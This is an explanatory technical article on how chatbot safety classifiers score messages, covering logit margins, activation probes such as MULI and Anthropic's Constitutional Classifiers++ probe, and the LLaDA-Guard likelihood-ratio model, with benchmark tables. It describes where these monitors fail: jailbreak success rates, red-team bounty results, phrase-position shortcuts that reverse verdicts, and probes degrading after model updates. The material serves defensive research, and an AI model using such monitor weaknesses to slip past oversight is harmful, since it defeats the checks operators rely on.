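Suppose h is (2, −1, 3), the weights are (1, 0, 1) for "unsafe" and (0, 1, 1) for "safe", and there are no biases. The logits are 5 and 2, so the margin is 3. The difference between the weights is (1, −1, 0), and its dot product with h is also 3. The third number in h raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the margin.

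The margin therefore measures how far h extends in one fixed direction. A trained linear head has the same form, s = v · h + b, but the developer fits v and b to labelled messages. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) trains a safety classifier with one list of weights per class and defines its direction as w₁ − w₀, which is the margin's formula with classes in place of words.

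If v equals w_unsafe − w_safe and b equals the difference in biases, the head returns the margin. The best-fitting head's training loss is therefore no higher than the margin's. That head can still do worse than the margin on new messages, because the developer has to fit thousands of weights to a limited number of labels.

Some models cap their logits, which breaks the linear relation. A common cap replaces each logit z with c × tanh(z/c), so no logit can exceed c. With c = 30, logits of 8 and 0 become 7.8 and 0, while logits of 28 and 20 become 22.0 and 17.5. Both pairs have a margin of 8 before capping, but their margins afterward are 7.8 and 4.5. The capped margin can therefore rank messages differently from the uncapped one.

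### What a trained head or probe needs

A prompted guard model can apply a rewritten policy without retraining, but a head trained on labels from the old policy may keep applying that policy until the developer retrains it on new labels. Heads and probes also need access to the model's internal states, not just its log-probabilities.

In return, a probe can read several layers at once, and it can read them from the chatbot itself. The chatbot has to process the conversation anyway, so the operator doesn't have to run a separate guard model.

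A prompt can help a probe too. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) studies probes that read the chatbot's state after it has processed an instruction added to the end of the user's message. The software then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. The paper cites earlier work in which a description of the task improved safety monitoring on unfamiliar data. That result doesn't show that a probe would follow a rewritten policy the way a prompted guard model can.

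In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) compared heads with answer tokens by fine-tuning classifiers for users' messages and for a chatbot's replies, once with a linear head and once to predict the next word. Their prompt for users' messages ends with "The dialog was", after which the model writes either "harmful" or "not harmful". Predicting the next word worked better for both classifiers, and the gain was larger on users' messages.

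The researchers suggest three reasons for the gain. Predicting a word is closer to the model's pretraining, a head adds new weights that can overfit, and the prompt describes the task. But a head could also read the hidden state after a description of the task, so some of the gain may come from the prompt rather than from the logits. Sharma and colleagues still chose a head for replies, because a head made it simpler to score each token as the chatbot wrote it. A head can also produce useful scores, as ResponseGuard's did.

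### Reading the chatbot's first token

*Toxicity Detection for Free* (Hu, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector called MULI that uses the chatbot's own logits. MULI sends the user's message to the chatbot and reads the probability p of every possible first token of the reply. It converts each probability to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and rescales the log-odds so that every token has the same mean and spread on the training data. The score is a weighted sum of the rescaled values.

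The researchers fitted the weights by logistic regression, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes most weights towards zero and leaves a small set of useful tokens. They trained MULI on 5,082 ToxicChat prompts, with Llama 2 7B as the chatbot, and tested it on 4,721 harmless and 362 harmful prompts from the same source. For comparison, they scored Llama Guard by its logit margin.

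| Detector | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 0.1% FPR | Recall at 0.01% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MULI | 81.2% | 42.5% | 24.0% |
| Llama Guard, logit margin | 49.7% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 39.0% | 6.1% | 2.8% |
| Chatbot's logit for "Cannot" alone | 34.0% | 8.3% | 5.5% |

With 4,721 harmless prompts, an FPR of 0.1% allows four false alarms and 0.01% allows none, so the last two columns depend on a few prompts. MULI also had the advantage of being trained on ToxicChat. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, the version of MULI trained on ToxicChat had a recall of 37.2% at 1% FPR, compared with 34.9% for Llama Guard. At 0.1% FPR, the recalls were 24.9% and 14.6%.

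MULI's inputs describe how the chatbot would begin its reply, so they partly measure its tendency to refuse. Hu and colleagues found that words such as "Sorry" tend to get higher logits after harmful messages, even when the chatbot goes on to answer. In the trained detector, "Unable" and "Cannot" were among the 1% of tokens with the largest weights.

A chatbot's tendency to refuse doesn't always match an operator's policy. A homework app might forbid gambling tips that its chatbot would give, or allow a request that the chatbot tends to refuse. The three harmless ToxicChat prompts with the highest MULI scores were all requests for sexual or risqué text. An operator can't correct such cases by editing a policy, because MULI's prompt doesn't contain one.

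The score also depends on how the developer trained the chatbot. MULI worked better on chatbots that resist jailbreaks. Its recall at 0.1% FPR was 43.9% with Llama 2 7B in this comparison, 28.7% with Llama 3 8B and 9.4% with GPT-2, an older model without safety training. GPT-2 never learned to refuse harmful requests, so MULI probably also uses other information about the message.

This is easier to understand from the formula for a logit. If a_i is the weight on token i's logit, then, apart from a constant,

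Σ_i a_i z_i = (Σ_i a_i w_i) · h

Hu and colleagues also trained a version of MULI on raw logits, and it caught 45.0% of harmful prompts at a 0.1% false positive rate. Because a weighted sum of logits is a linear function of the chatbot's last hidden state, this version can use any information there that a linear reading can extract.

Reading more layers may help further. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) uses a probe that selects information from different tokens and layers of Llama-3.2-3B. On ToxicChat, it reports an AUPRC of 0.898 for the probe and 0.829 for MULI. Hu and colleagues had measured 0.913 for MULI with Llama 2 7B, so the choice of chatbot may matter as much as the choice of layers.

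### Anthropic's probes

The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ reads the chatbot's activations at every layer and produces a logit after each token. Training it is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, and harmful and harmless replies may begin with the same harmless sentence. Ordinary cross-entropy loss would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that sentence, although nothing harmful has appeared yet.

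Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. They averaged the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so one unusual token can't produce a high score by itself. They then weighted the loss at each position t by

exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

where z̄_t is the averaged logit, the sum runs over all scored positions s, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the highest logits dominate.

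Suppose a reply has averaged logits of −4, −3 and 2 at three positions, which get weights of 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991. If the exchange is harmful, the probe can give the harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all of the loss comes from the false alarm at the third position. This weighting suits a filter that stops a reply after a single flag.

The probe adds very little computation. For a chatbot with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

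The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get information about weapons. They compared it with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and another about a third the size, all at a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat. About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

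Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than combining the two fine-tuned classifiers, probably because the probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's. The researchers chose the weights using the test set, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

These were recorded attacks, so nobody had adapted them to the probe. Cunningham and colleagues then paid people to attack the finished system, in which a probe decides which exchanges a classifier also checks. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability, meaning an attack that obtained detailed answers to at least six of eight target questions. They had found five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-classifier system. At the earlier rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced one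 or none about 48% of the time, so the lower rate isn't strong evidence of better security. The clearer gain is that the new system used about an eighth of the compute.

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) also found that probes reusing the chatbot's activations could compete with separate text classifiers while using much less computation. A probe also helped in a test where fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened Qwen2.5-14B's safety training. Half of jailbreaks succeeded against the fine-tuned model. Blocking the exchanges that the probe flagged cut this to 4.2%, with a small rise in refusals of harmless requests.

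Probes don't always work on new data, however. *Speculative Probing* (2026) trained several probes for Qwen3.5-9B on one safety dataset and tested them on another. One design's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 69.0%, while another reached 79.0% on the new dataset. An operator who compared the designs only on the original dataset might have chosen the wrong one.

A model update can also change the activations that a probe reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out that earlier studies usually tested probes on the model they were trained on. An operator should therefore retest a probe after fine-tuning the chatbot or lowering its numerical precision. An answer-token score from a separate guard model doesn't depend on the chatbot's activations.

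### Scoring the text under each label

LLaDA-Guard, the guard model from *Safety Reconstructed*, reverses the usual question. Instead of estimating the probability of a label given the message, it estimates the probability of the message given each label:

s = log p(message | unsafe) − log p(message | safe)

When it checks a chatbot's reply, it scores only the reply and keeps the user's message visible as context.

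The underlying model, LLaDA, is a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. To estimate s, the software hides about 15% of the tokens and measures how well the model predicts them with the label "unsafe" visible, then repeats this with "safe". By default, it averages the results over three random choices of hidden tokens.

Suppose the software hides 3 of a message's 20 tokens. Their log-probabilities add up to −3.5 under "unsafe" and −3.9 under "safe", so the difference is 0.4. Multiplying this by 20/3 to scale it to the whole message gives a score of 2.7. If harmful and harmless messages are equally common, that score corresponds to about a 94% probability that the message is harmful.

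*Safety Reconstructed* argues that training a model to predict one verdict token encourages shortcuts. Any feature that separates the training labels lowers the loss, and the loss doesn't require the model to account for the rest of the message. In one example, the researchers revealed a request for credit card details to four guard models a little at a time, then moved the phrase "credit card details" and repeated the test. The phrase dominated the verdicts of the standard guard models, and moving it could reverse them.

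A broader test placed the harmful part of a prompt at the beginning, middle or end of increasing amounts of filler. LLaDA-Guard's F1 stayed close to its best, while several standard models did much worse when the harmful part came early in a long prompt.

The theoretical case for the new score is weaker. *Safety Reconstructed* cites the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which implies that a threshold on the true likelihood ratio gives the highest possible recall at a fixed FPR. But by Bayes' rule, the true log-odds of the two labels differ from the log of that ratio only by a constant, so a perfect verdict model would rank messages in the same order. LLaDA-Guard can have an advantage only if it learns a better approximation. Its main training loss is still cross-entropy on the label, which can reward shortcuts, though a second loss term rewards it for predicting the text under the correct label.

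Some of the problems may come from the prompt. The researchers attached each of 250 safe replies to a safe user message and then to an unsafe one. The unsafe message raised the share of replies flagged by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. There was no increase for ShieldGemma, which also uses answer tokens but has separate prompt templates for messages and replies.

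The table shows averages over six datasets, along with accuracy on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. F1 uses a threshold of 0.5.

| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | Accuracy on PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.927 | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 84.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.873 | 78.1% | 94.8% |

LLaDA-Guard had the highest F1 of the thirteen models by a very small margin and was also the best calibrated on average. Qwen3Guard ranked messages better, so an operator who can adjust the threshold might prefer it. *Safety Reconstructed* doesn't report recall at a fixed false positive rate.

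The researchers also used LLaDA-Guard's own weights to read the verdict token. Scoring the text raised the average AUPRC across five datasets from 0.889 to 0.916 and F1 by 4.1 points compared with reading the token. But they had trained those weights to score text, so the result doesn't show that this method is better in general. A fairer test would train a second copy of LLaDA to predict the verdict and compare it with LLaDA-Guard.

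LLaDA-Guard needs six forward passes by default, three for each label, while a standard guard model needs one. The passes can run in parallel, but they still take more compute. Hiding each word in turn and recomputing the score can also help reviewers see which words raised it most. The tests covered only English text with fixed safe/unsafe labels, so they don't show whether LLaDA-Guard can follow a policy rewritten by an operator.
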